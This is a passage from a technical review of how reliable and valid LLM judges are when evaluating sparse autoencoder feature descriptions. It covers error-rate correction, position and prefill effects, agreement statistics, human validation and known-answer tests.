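Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If these values applied to the judge's choice between the turn-averaged SAE and the per-token SAE pooled by maximum, the correction would raise the observed 79.7% to (0.797 − 0.3)/0.6, or 82.8%.

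Sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from comparisons that people have also judged, which adds uncertainty. With 100 such comparisons of each kind, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of about 4.6 points for the corrected figure, five times that of the uncorrected one. They also tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbots. For all seven, the corrected estimate was less precise than one based on the human labels alone, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

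The formula fails for a judge close to chance. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, the denominator is 0.1, so an observed rate of 52% is corrected to 70% and one of 53% to 80%. An observed rate of 79.7% is corrected to 347%, which is impossible, so the assumed error rates must be wrong. If both are 0.5, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined.

The denominator can be zero even when the observed win rate is far from 50%. Suppose a judge favors abstract phrases and chooses the turn-averaged list 79.7% of the time, whichever list is more complete. Its sensitivity is 0.797 and its specificity is 0.203, which add up to 1, so the denominator is zero. The verdicts would match the published head-to-head result exactly but contain no information about which list is more complete.

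A judge's error rates may also differ between the methods it evaluates. Fiedler shows this with two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answering biology questions from an exam-style benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). Another method, which used separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points.

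Fiedler therefore recommends that researchers report whether they have corrected their results, which sources of randomness their intervals include, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system. If these rates are low or differ between systems, they should make a weaker claim rather than choose the correction that gives the most favourable result. For the coverage test, following this advice would mean estimating the judge's error rates separately for each pair of configurations. With 200 human-labelled comparisons per pair, the ten pairs would require 2,000 in total.

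## Whether the judge repeats its verdict

Correcting for a judge's errors only works if the judge makes the same errors the next time it runs. A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict on the same lists, under the same criterion, when something irrelevant changes. The change may be another run of the same prompt, a different order of the lists, a different format or wording of the prompt, or a different language model as the judge. Reliability doesn't guarantee validity, since a judge that always picks the list with the longer phrases would be perfectly reliable.

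### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the share of verdicts that stay the same when some detail of the comparison changes, such as the order of the lists. If a judge compares two lists on 100 turns, then repeats the comparisons in the opposite order and chooses the same list both times on 70 turns, that share is 70%. A judge that chose at random would get about 50%, and one that always chose the first list would get 0%. Some researchers combine both orders into a single verdict. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders.

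Raw agreement can look impressive when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if the two judges gave their verdicts independently, each at its usual rate. If two judges each choose the turn-averaged list on 90% of turns, independent verdicts would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of turns. If the judges agree on 84%, κ is only 0.02/0.18 = 0.11. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges with 541,000 judgments and found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement for every judge.

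Researchers usually report Spearman's rank correlation for ratings. It depends only on the order of the ratings, so two judges agree perfectly by this measure even if one always rates a point lower than the other.

Kendall's W extends the idea to more than two rankings. If m judges rank n lists and S is the sum of the squared deviations of the lists' rank totals from their mean, then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

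W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every list has the same rank total. Suppose two judges rank lists A, B and C in that order and a third ranks them B, A, C. The rank totals are 4, 5 and 9, and their mean is 6. The squared differences from the mean add up to S = 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, so W = 168/216 = 0.78. The same formula works for several runs of one judge, so it would suit a repeat of the five-way coverage test.

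### The prefill experiment

Der and colleagues tested a seemingly harmless change of format called prefill, in which the researcher writes the start of the judge's answer. For example, the researcher might add "The more complete list is" after the prompt, and the model continues from there. Prefill is common when a program has to read the answer, because it leaves the model little room to reply in an unexpected form. Der and colleagues do not give the wording they used.

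Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, did the pairwise coverage test with and without prefill. The table shows how often each judge preferred the turn-averaged SAE's list.

| Win rate of the turn-averaged SAE | Sonnet, no prefill | Sonnet, prefill | Haiku, no prefill | Haiku, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 83.1% | 49.1% | 62.7% | 82.7% |
| Against per-token, maximum | 74.8% | 50.6% | 67.8% | 84.4% |

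Prefill lowered the average win rate by 34 points with Sonnet and raised it by 20 points with Haiku. A researcher who tried it only with Haiku could have concluded that prefill makes a judge more decisive, but the same change would have eliminated the result with Sonnet. Neither format is therefore a safe default, and testing the format with one judge is weak evidence of how it will affect another, even one from the same developer.

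Der and colleagues do not explain why the effects were opposite. Prefill may prevent a judge from comparing the lists in writing before it answers. That could explain Sonnet's result, but it would not explain why Haiku's preference became stronger.

### Which judge to discard

Der and colleagues conclude that Sonnet with prefill is not a reliable judge for this task, because its verdicts look like chance and the other three settings all favour the turn-averaged SAE. They are probably right, but a win rate near 50% is not in itself a sign of unreliability. Three very different judges would produce it when the lists appear in random order:

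| Judge's behaviour | Win rate | Same verdict when repeated | Same verdict when swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always names the first list | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Firmly prefers each method on half the turns | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The last of these judges is perfectly reliable and would find the two methods equally good. Der and colleagues report only win rates for Sonnet with prefill. Repeating and swapping a few hundred comparisons would have shown which kind of judge it becomes.

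The results against weak competitors are better evidence against the prefilled judge. If the turn-averaged SAE's 49.1% average covers the same four opponents as in the main test, it won (4 × 49.1 − 50.6)/3 = 48.6% of its comparisons with the other three. One of these three was the nested SAE pooled by maximum, which won only 3.4% of its comparisons in the main test and also came last in the matching test, where the right answer is known. A judge that rates the turn-averaged SAE about equal to these opponents overall is probably not comparing the lists properly. Sonnet's verdicts without prefill also show that it can detect differences between the lists.

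The other three settings agree on the winner, but this is limited evidence that the turn-averaged lists are more complete. All three use Claude models, the same summaries and the same descriptions, so a shared preference for abstract phrases would make them agree even if the lists were not more complete. The settings also differ on the margin. Haiku's average of 62.7% without prefill is closer to the 49.1% from the rejected setting than to the 83.1% from the setting that Der and colleagues kept.

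Choosing a judge by its result is risky because it favours settings that produce a clear winner. Suppose two methods have equal coverage, but quirks of the judge settings make the first method's win rate vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points. If a researcher tries four settings and keeps the one that most favours the first method, its win rate will be 65% on average. The extra 15 points come entirely from the selection, and a larger sample of turns would not remove them.

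The setting used in the main text gives the turn-averaged SAE its highest average of the four settings, although Haiku with prefill favours it more against the per-token SAE pooled by maximum. Nothing suggests that Der and colleagues chose the setting for this reason, and the more capable model without prefill is an obvious default. They also published all four results, and the turn-averaged SAE also wins on the embedding measure, which uses no judge. But researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the setting with a test that favours no method. For example, they could replace half the descriptions in a list with ones from an unrelated turn and ask the judge to compare the two versions. A judge that often prefers the damaged list is unsuitable, whichever SAE the list came from.

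### Two results for the same setting

Der and colleagues say all their main-text results come from Sonnet without prefill. Yet the turn-averaged SAE's win rates are lower in the prefill experiment than in the main text: 83.1% versus 87.9% on average, and 74.8% versus 79.7% against the per-token SAE pooled by maximum. Der and colleagues do not explain these differences or give the number of turns in the prefill experiment.

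If the prefill experiment also used 2,000 turns, the standard error of the difference between 79.7% and 74.8% would be about 1.3 points, and chance would be very unlikely to explain it. With 200 turns, the standard error would be about 3.2 points, and a difference of 4.9 points would be unremarkable. A small change to the prompt, the descriptions or the length of the lists could also explain the difference. The turn-averaged SAE wins either way, but the thousands of verdicts behind the 87.9% figure do not guarantee that it is accurate to within a point.

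### Repeated runs

Der and colleagues do not report how often their judge would repeat a verdict, so the best evidence comes from judges of ordinary text, mostly chatbot answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) paired an answer from GPT-4o-mini with one from GPT-4o on each of 29 tasks, then had two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare each pair 50 times. The flip rate, which is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one, averaged 13.6%.

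The instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and each judge had several tasks on which it never changed its verdict. But each also had eight tasks with flip rates above 20%. On one reasoning task the rate reached 56%, which could exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie. The answers were deliberately chosen to be close in quality, and both averaged over 9 out of 10 when rated separately, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for unequal answers. By analogy, the coverage judge should be more consistent when comparing the turn-averaged list with a poor nested one than when comparing the two per-token lists.

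Taking the majority of several verdicts makes the result more stable, but it can require many votes. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases. Matching that majority 95% of the time took 11 votes on average. For the less stable half of the tasks, matching it 90% of the time took 15 votes. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, also reduces flips. Reducing it from 1 to 0, where the model should always choose the most probable word, cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

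Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers in the 50 trials, so some of the flips may be due to order. GPT-4o-mini preferred "answer A" on 21 of the 29 tasks, which he interprets as a bias towards the first position. He acknowledges that the judge may instead have preferred its own answers, because answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini.

### The order of the candidates

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, separated the effects of order and repetition. They gave four small, openly available judges 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark where one answer in each pair is known to be correct, and 1,802 pairs from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers. The judges always chose the most probable next word. The researchers also repeated the comparison in the original order for 100 of the JudgeBench pairs.

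| Judge | JudgeBench verdicts changed by swapping | MT-Bench verdicts changed by swapping | Changed by repeating (of 100) | Changed by swapping (of the same 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 37.9% | 0 | 47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 17.2% | 0 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 17.3% | 0 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 19.2% | 0 | 43 |

Swapping the order of the answers changed between a fifth and a half of these judges' verdicts, although the judges appeared perfectly reliable when the comparisons were repeated in the same order. In the original order, they chose the correct answer for 60–69% of the pairs whose verdict stayed the same after the swap, but for only 47–51% of the pairs whose verdict changed.

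Larger judges can also give repeatable verdicts that depend on order. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), where Gemini-3-pro compared edited videos, three runs in the same order agreed on 83–87% of verdicts, yet swapping the videos changed the win rates dramatically. *Reliability without Validity* found that judges with highly repeatable verdicts often had a severe position bias. It also found that some judges shifted by as many as 14 places in the quality ranking between benchmarks, so a judge that performs well on chatbot answers may be a poor choice for feature descriptions.

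Der and colleagues randomised the order of the lists in the pairwise test. This keeps position bias from favouring one method but does not remove it from the verdicts. Suppose a judge names the first list on a share b of turns regardless of content, and on the rest prefers method A with probability w. With a random order, A's expected win rate is

(1 − b)w + b/2

If the judge picks whichever list comes first in 30% of comparisons (b) and prefers A's list in 90% of the rest (w), A wins 78% of the time when the order is random. A would win 93% of the time if its list always came first and 63% if it always came second. With random ordering, position bias therefore pulls the win rate towards 50%, as do random flips in the judge's verdicts. The published 79.7% could understate how consistently the judge prefers the turn-averaged list when position plays no part. Showing every pair in both orders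 would measure b but require twice as many verdicts.

Shaik and colleagues looked for a way to find the vulnerable verdicts with less compute. They trained a linear classifier on the judge's activations just before it answered to predict whether swapping would change the verdict. Its AUROC on JudgeBench ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, higher than that of a predictor combining the judge's stated confidence, its word probabilities and the length of the answers. The method needs access to the judge's activations, so outside researchers can't use it on Claude.

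Order can affect the other formats too. For five-way rankings, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found that each position received between 17.9% and 22.4% of first places over 15,000 rankings, close to the 20% expected from an unbiased judge. An effect of that size could not produce the turn-averaged SAE's 44% of first places, even if its list had always been in the best position. For ratings, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores can bias the judge. It proposes rotating the scores through the positions and combining the results.

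### Prompt wording and temperature

Different wording can change a verdict, just as a different order can. Yagubyan wrote two versions of the judge's prompt with the same meaning and tried both on ten tasks, with 20 trials per version. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Averaging over many turns reduces the effect of random flips, but averaging over even 2,000 turns cannot remove an effect of wording if the judge uses the same prompt for all of them.

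Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured these sources of disagreement separately. They combined each wording of the prompt with both orders of the answers and repeated every combination several times. The total disagreement is the probability that two verdicts differ when the wording and order are chosen at random for each. It splits exactly into four parts:

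total = wording + order + interaction + repetition

Interaction is the part caused by the effect of order depending on the wording. Repetition is the average probability that two verdicts with the same wording and order differ.

Feng and colleagues applied this to Qwen3.6-27B with 40 pairs of answers, 48 wordings and four calls for each combination. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the repetition part from 0.354 to 0.006, so the judge almost always gave the same verdict when a call was repeated. But the wording part rose from 0.011 to 0.054, and the order part from 0.055 to 0.178. This can happen if, for example, one prompt gives the judge a slight preference for list A and another gives it a slight preference for list B. At a high temperature, both prompts produce a mixture of verdicts. At zero, the first always produces A and the second always produces B, so repeated calls agree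 perfectly but the verdict depends entirely on the prompt.

When order affected the verdict at zero temperature, the judge often chose whichever answer came first. Across five collections of verdicts, Feng and colleagues found 929 cases in which four calls, two in each order, had split evenly between the answers. In 905 of them, Qwen had chosen the first answer every time. The relative sizes of the four parts also varied by judge. In another comparison, repetition accounted for 76% of the disagreement for Qwen and 89% for GPT-OSS, while order was the largest part for Gemma-3-27B and for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the judges in the prefill experiment. Repeating the prompt and taking a majority vote would therefore help much more with Qwen than with Haiku.

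Testing several wordings with only one or two calls each can also be misleading, because random variation between calls looks like an effect of wording. To check this, Feng and colleagues gave identical prompts different labels and called Qwen twice for each. The usual calculation gave a wording effect of 0.041, although there was none. Their corrected version, which compares distinct calls with each other, gave −0.005. When they compared two judges, the correction reversed which one appeared more sensitive to wording.

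These experiments all used general text, or in one case video, rather than lists of feature descriptions. They show which tests a coverage judge needs, but its error rates could be higher or lower than the ones they found. A list of 128 loosely related phrases is harder to read than a chatbot's answer, but many of the comparisons should be easier because some configurations differ greatly.

### Agreement between judge models

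*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports agreement between two judges from different developers. An expander sparse autoencoder (SAE) saves storage by letting each feature's direction use only a few of the coordinates in the activation vector. To test whether this makes the features harder to interpret, Mendoza-Smith took 25 features from each of three SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activations have 512 coordinates. Each feature used all 512 coordinates in the first SAE, 200 in the second and 7 in the third.

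For each of the 75 features, he prepared a page with the 15 passages that most activated it. The pages had anonymous labels, so the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, could not tell which SAE a feature came from. Each judge rated the passages' coherence from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (a clear common theme) and suggested a short label. Each judge rated every page three times at temperature zero.

| Coordinates per feature | Mean coherence | 95% interval | Features given a label |
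|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (standard) | 3.59 | 3.21–3.96 | 100% |
| 200 | 3.72 | 3.34–4.06 | 96% |
| 7 | 2.83 | 2.43–3.27 | 84% |

The Spearman correlation between the two judges' average ratings was 0.74. If the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, the judges would put about 77% of randomly chosen pairs of features in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated ratings. This agreement is substantial enough to make the drop in coherence for the smallest SAE credible, especially as the drop is large. The difference of 0.13 between the other two SAEs is too small to interpret, as Mendoza-Smith recognises.

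The correlation doesn't show whether the judges agreed about the SAEs, because he reports only their average rating for each one. Part of the 0.74 may come from both judges giving low scores to the SAE with 7 coordinates, in which case they would agree less on features from the same SAE. The three calls per judge also test very little, since he used the same prompt at a temperature that suppresses most random variation. The judges rated passages, not descriptions, so the result applies to the coherence of features and only indirectly to judging an explainer's phrases.

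*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports higher correlations, from 0.87 to 0.90, between four judges who graded 250 answers to questions about images. But the researchers had selected equal numbers of answers from every part of the scoring range. Such a sample produces higher correlations than one with mostly middling scores, because judges find it easier to agree on the order of very good and very bad answers than on the order of answers of similar quality.

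For the coverage test, the published win rates limit how often the two judges can have agreed. Without prefill, Sonnet chose the turn-averaged list in 83.1% of its comparisons and Haiku in 62.7%. If they judged the same pairs, they agreed on at most 79.6% of them. Independent verdicts at those rates would agree 58.4% of the time, so Cohen's kappa would be at most 0.51. Yagubyan also found a kappa of 0.51 for his two judges, which agreed on 22 of 29 tasks. The actual kappa for Sonnet and Haiku could be much lower, and Der and colleagues could calculate it from the individual verdicts they already have.

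## Whether the judge is right

A judge is valid if its verdicts reflect the property the researcher wants to measure. For coverage, this means the judge picks whichever list describes the text more completely. A judge can pass every reliability test and still be invalid.

The summary of the paragraph on apples and oranges lists the paragraph's domain as food, its text type as a short expository paragraph, and its numbers and historical orientation as absent. Suppose a judge counts how many of these fields a list has a phrase about, without checking whether the phrases are true.

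| List | Descriptions | Fields with a phrase on the same subject | Fields described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Facts about food", "Numerical measurements", "Historical timelines" | 3 | 1 |
| B | "Facts about food", "Short explanatory paragraphs" | 2 | 2 |

This judge will choose A on every run, in either order and at any temperature. It will also always agree with any other judge that counts the same way. But B is the more complete list, so the judge is wrong every time, and collecting more of its verdicts will never reveal the mistake. Researchers have to compare its verdicts with something else, such as people's answers or cases whose answer they already know.

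### Agreement with people

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) checked its judge, GPT-4o mini, on a three-way matching task. The researchers amplified one feature while a language model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two randomly chosen features. This produced three sets of 12 short texts. The judge read a description of the first feature and had to pick the set that matched it. For example, when the researchers amplified a feature described as about gaming and players, one continuation included the phrase "the game is not really balanced".

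Three graduate students did the same task for 100 features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then applied the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the judge each agree with the remaining people. Suppose that, for one feature, Ana, Ben and the judge choose set 1 and Cem chooses set 2. When Cem is left out, the judge agrees with both Ana and Ben, while Cem agrees with neither.

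| Person left out | Answers of the other two | Left-out person agrees with | Judge agrees with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 and 2 | one of two | one of two | tie |
| Ben | 1 and 2 | one of two | one of two | tie |
| Cem | 1 and 1 | neither | both | judge ahead |

For each person, let ρ_J be the share of features on which the judge agrees with the others at least as well as that person does, and let ρ_P be the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. A tie counts towards both. The judge passes against that person if the data show, at a chosen level of significance, that

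ρ_J > ρ_P − ε

A language model is much cheaper than a person, so the allowance ε lets it pass as a judge even if it is slightly worse. Gur-Arieh and colleagues set ε to 0.15, so their judge could fall short by almost 15 percentage points and still pass. The winning rate ω is the share of people against whom the judge passes. Their judge passed against all three students, with a p-value of 0.03, so ω was 1.

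The result supports using this judge for this task, but the test depends on how good the people are. If the judge and all three students chose sets at random, they would be equally good on average. With 100 features and a 5% significance level, the allowance of ε = 0.15 would then let the judge pass against any one student about 70% of the time. Passing therefore means that the judge is a reasonable substitute for these people, but it doesn't show whether they can do the task.

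Gur-Arieh and colleagues know which feature they amplified, so they can also count correct answers. On one group of features from Gemma 2, the judge chose the right set for 56.5% of the descriptions based on words that a feature promotes, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They report that the judge did better than the students, and suggest that people find it hard to notice subtle changes across many short texts.

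They also ran a study closer to a comparison of methods. Six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 features for how well they captured what activates the feature and how the feature affects the model's output. Descriptions based on activating examples did better on what activates the feature, those based on promoted words did better on its effect on the output, and descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best on both questions. The automated scores show the same pattern. This agreement is useful evidence because a judge can make many individual mistakes and still rank methods correctly. But with only three methods, a random ranking would match the automated one on a given question one time in six. The students also saw the activating examples that some of the descriptions were based on, which may have favoured those descriptions.

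### A high match rate

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, report much higher agreement with people. They propose a change to SAE training that discourages splitting one concept across several features. To check that the features remain interpretable, they had GPT-5-mini write a description of each feature from 15 examples and, in a separate call, predict which of 15 new excerpts would activate it.

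Three people repeated the whole procedure for 30 features, writing their own descriptions and then making 450 predictions each. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the average correlation between their feature scores and the model's was only 0.74.

A match rate can be misleading if few excerpts activate the feature. A match rate of 97.3% over 450 excerpts means about 12 disagreements. The table shows what these 12 would imply if the person and the judge each marked the same number of excerpts as active.

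| Excerpts that each marks active | Match rate of a judge that always answers "inactive" | Both mark active | Only one marks active | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (2%) | 98% | 3 | 12 | 0.32 |
| 45 (10%) | 90% | 39 | 12 | 0.85 |
| 225 (50%) | 50% | 219 | 12 | 0.95 |

A 97.3% match rate between the person and the judge would be excellent if half the excerpts were active. If only 2% were active, the two would agree on just 3 of the 15 excerpts that either of them marked active, and a judge that ignored the description and always answered "inactive" would have a higher match rate.

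Jin and colleagues print one set of 15 excerpts, for a feature active on words for round shapes, and six of them contain "round" or "circular". If this is typical, the match rate reflects real agreement. The correlation is lower because it measures whether people and the model find the same features easy to predict. A feature's score is the share of its 15 excerpts that the model or the person sorts correctly, so one excerpt changes it by 0.067. The averages for the five SAE designs are between 0.876 and 0.924, which leaves little room for features to differ, so a few disagreements are enough to change their order. The sample is also small, and with 30 features a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% interval from about 0.52 to 0.87.

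Neither figure shows that the judge can tell the better SAE designs apart. The modified SAE scored 0.9239 and the design it builds on scored 0.9208, a difference of 0.3 percentage points. The judge disagrees with people on 2.7% of excerpts, nine times that difference. If even a small part of this disagreement favoured one design, it could reverse their order. When Jin and colleagues trained each design five times at one level of sparsity, the original averaged 0.9311 and the modified one 0.9309. They conclude only that their change does not significantly affect interpretability, and the evidence supports this.

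As a further check, they repeated the scoring with GPT-5. Within each design, its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at between 0.81 and 0.94, and both models' scores put the five designs in the same order. The two models, which come from the same developer, agreed with each other more closely than GPT-5-mini agreed with people, though the two comparisons used different samples.

### When people do a different task

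Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, used both people and language-model judges to evaluate CLVQ-VAE, a method that assigns each word's activation to one vector from a fixed collection. Each vector is supposed to stand for a concept, which a reader sees as a set of words or sentences assigned to that vector.

Four language models acted as judges. They saw a text, the class that the model under study had predicted for it, such as "positive", and the concepts that four methods had found for the most influential word. They rated from 1 to 3 how well each concept would support the prediction. Garg and colleagues report that the judges ranked the concepts from their method, CLVQ-VAE, first in 66.7% of comparisons. To calculate this, the researchers averaged each method's ratings for every combination of dataset and model,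 then counted how often CLVQ-VAE had a higher average than a competitor. The percentage is therefore not the share of individual verdicts in favour of CLVQ-VAE, and a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 1. Over all the ratings, the averages were 1.89 for CLVQ-VAE and 1.82, 1.80 and 1.68 for the others, all slightly below "fair" on the scale.

In the human study, 14 people saw word clouds for 19 sentences from film reviews, but not the sentences themselves, and guessed whether the model had classified each sentence as positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time with the concepts from CLVQ-VAE and 54% of the time with those from a clustering method. Random guesses would be right half the time, so the clustering concepts conveyed almost nothing about the prediction.

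This is good evidence for the method, but it does not directly validate the judges. The judges were given the prediction and assessed whether a concept supported it, while the people had to infer the prediction from the concept. A weak concept looks better when the answer is already given. For example, a judge told that a review is positive may give a concept a 3 because two words in a mixed list are cheerful, although nobody could have inferred "positive" from the list. The judges' instructions, which are to be flexible and accept any recognisable theme that plausibly supports the prediction, make this more likely.

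The people also compared CLVQ-VAE only with clustering, the method that the judges rated lowest, so their answers can't show whether the judges were right to prefer CLVQ-VAE to the two closer competitors. The 266 guesses per method are less informative than 266 independent guesses would be. The 14 people agreed so closely on CLVQ-VAE (a kappa of 0.86) that they provided little more than one independent answer per sentence. With 19 sentences, a rate of 78% has a standard error of about 9 points.

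A more direct check would give the judges the same task as the people. The judges would see only the word clouds and guess the prediction, and the researchers could compare their score on each sentence with the human score.

None of these studies asked people to compare two whole lists, as the coverage judge does. Showing people the structured summary and the two lists would test whether the judge reads this material correctly. Showing them the original turn instead of the summary would also test whether the summary is a fair reference. A judge could agree with people in the first study but not in the second, for example if people care about names and figures that the summary's 24 fields leave out.

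### Cases with a known answer

People can be wrong too, so some researchers use examples whose correct description they know in advance. Schwettmann and colleagues did this in 2023 with FIND, a benchmark of functions. A simple function might be active on names of animals, except in headlines. A valid judge should rank the description "animals outside headlines" above "animals", "headlines" and "nature", and researchers can count how often it does.

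Real features are less tidy than functions written for a test, so a judge that recognises "animals outside headlines" may still struggle with a feature that has three loosely related uses. Researchers can get closer to real conditions by training a language model to behave in a known way, but then the supposed answer may be wrong. Kempf and colleagues' version of Gemma, for example, rarely showed the assumption it was trained to make.

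Comparing a list with a damaged copy can help researchers choose a judge, and it also lets them check the judge's verdict on coverage, because they know which list is more complete. If they write one true description for each of the 24 fields of a summary and replace half of the descriptions in the copy, a valid judge must prefer the complete list.

A harder version addresses the worry that the judge prefers abstract phrases. Most facts about a text can be worded abstractly or concretely, such as "Numbered lists" or "Lines beginning with 1, 2 and 3". Researchers could write both wordings and pair them as follows.

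| Lists in the comparison | A judge that measures coverage picks | A judge that prefers abstract phrases picks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete list in abstract wording, half-complete list in specific wording | the complete list | the complete list |
| Complete list in specific wording, half-complete list in abstract wording | the complete list | the half-complete list |

Only the second comparison distinguishes the two judges. If the turn-averaged lists are both more complete and more abstract, the published tests of coverage resemble the first comparison.

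Known answers can also come from the model's own weights. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated which words each feature is most closely tied to and labelled the feature semantic if those words were similar to each other, as "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice" are for one feature. They then compared their labels with the answers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which was not shown these labels. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.83. Since half of the features in each sample were semantic, this corresponds to agreement on about 91.5% of all the features, and rare positives cannot have inflated the figure.

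This shows that the judge can recognise a coherent group of words, but not that the words explain what the feature does. To test that, Liu and Deng switched off 100 semantic features per layer and measured how much the model's score for each feature's main word changed. They compared each one with a non-semantic feature of similar strength, active at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. This result is partly expected, because they selected features whose directions favour a few words, but the measurement did not rely on a judge.

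### Networks with nothing to explain

Another check is to train SAEs on the activations of a language model with random weights and have an explainer describe the features. The descriptions cannot be about anything the model learned, because it was never trained. According to Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026), automated interpretability metrics do not distinguish such models from trained ones.

A random network still receives real text. It converts the word "design" into a particular set of numbers, which the later layers scramble in a consistent way. An SAE may therefore learn a feature that is active on "design", and a judge will be able to use the feature's description to predict when it is active. The judge is right to give the description a high score, but that score isn't evidence that the description explains how the trained model works.

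The same check would be valuable for whole lists. A list from a random network might still contain "The word 'apple'" and "Kettles and boiling water", and would then do well in the matching test. If it matched 90% of texts correctly, little of the 95% that Der and colleagues measured for the per-token SAE would come from what Qwen had learned. Turn-averaged lists would need their own comparison, because an average over scrambled words can still reveal a topic. The random network's score shows how much of the real score comes from the text alone, but it does not show that the judge is wrong.

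### Scores without a description

A test can also fail because the way the researcher prepared the material reveals the right answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* investigates this for fuzzing, the test with marked tokens, using Neuronpedia's stored results for 500 features of GPT-2 small.

Neuronpedia's active excerpts are 17 tokens long, and the software cuts each one so that the feature's strongest activation falls in the middle. In 91.3% of them, the peak is on the ninth token. The software marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, so it almost always marks the ninth. Inactive excerpts have no activation to mark, so the software picks positions with a random number generator. It restarts the generator for each excerpt, so the marks always fall on the same positions, which almost never include the ninth.

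In nearly every case, the right answer is therefore "yes" if the ninth token has a mark and "no" otherwise. A rule that answers this way, ignoring the description and the words of the excerpt, has a balanced accuracy (BA) of 0.979. The language models that had served as judges averaged 0.838. BA is the mean of the share of active excerpts that get a "yes" and the share of inactive excerpts that get a "no", so guessing scores 0.5.

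There is a limit to what such a rule can achieve. Suppose it answers "yes" to a share q₊ of the active excerpts and q₋ of the inactive ones. Then

BA = ½(q₊ + 1 − q₋) = ½(1 + q₊ − q₋)

If the rule uses only the marks, q₊ − q₋ cannot exceed the total variation distance TV. This is the largest difference, over all possible groups of mark patterns, between how often active and inactive excerpts fall into the group. It follows that

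BA ≤ ½(1 + TV)

A small example uses only the number of marks.

| Number of marks | Active excerpts | Inactive excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

One or two marks occur in 80% of the active excerpts and none of the inactive ones, so TV is 0.8 and the limit is 0.9. The rule "answer yes unless there are four marks" reaches that limit. If the marks had the same distribution in both kinds of excerpt, TV would be zero and no rule based on marks could beat guessing. The study therefore proposes giving inactive excerpts marks copied from active ones, but does not include such a test.

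The figure of 0.979 depends on marks reconstructed from the program code, because Neuronpedia did not store them, and on an inference about which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in inactive excerpts had fallen on new random positions each time, the rule would score 0.880. These excerpts have 3.6 marks on average, so about one in five (3.6/17) would have a mark on the ninth token by chance. The rule would still beat the judges on average, but it would do so on only 523 of the 1,001 stored runs, a majority that could easily be due to chance.

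The number of marks is a second cue, and it does not depend on the positions. The software puts more marks on inactive excerpts than on active ones (3.6 against 1.9), and a rule that uses only the number of marks scores 0.969. The main conclusion, that one can pass this test without the description, is therefore better supported than the figure for the ninth token.

The judges do not appear to have relied heavily on the ninth token. Among the first 50 features, it pointed to the wrong answer in 16 excerpts per judge, but the judges still accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active excerpts and rejected all five inactive ones. Sixteen cases are too few to rule out that they used this cue, but a judge that relied heavily on it would also have scored far more than 0.838. It is less clear whether the judges used the number of marks. They did somewhat better on features for which the counting rule worked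 well (rank correlation of about 0.3), which may mean that they used the cue or that some features are easier.

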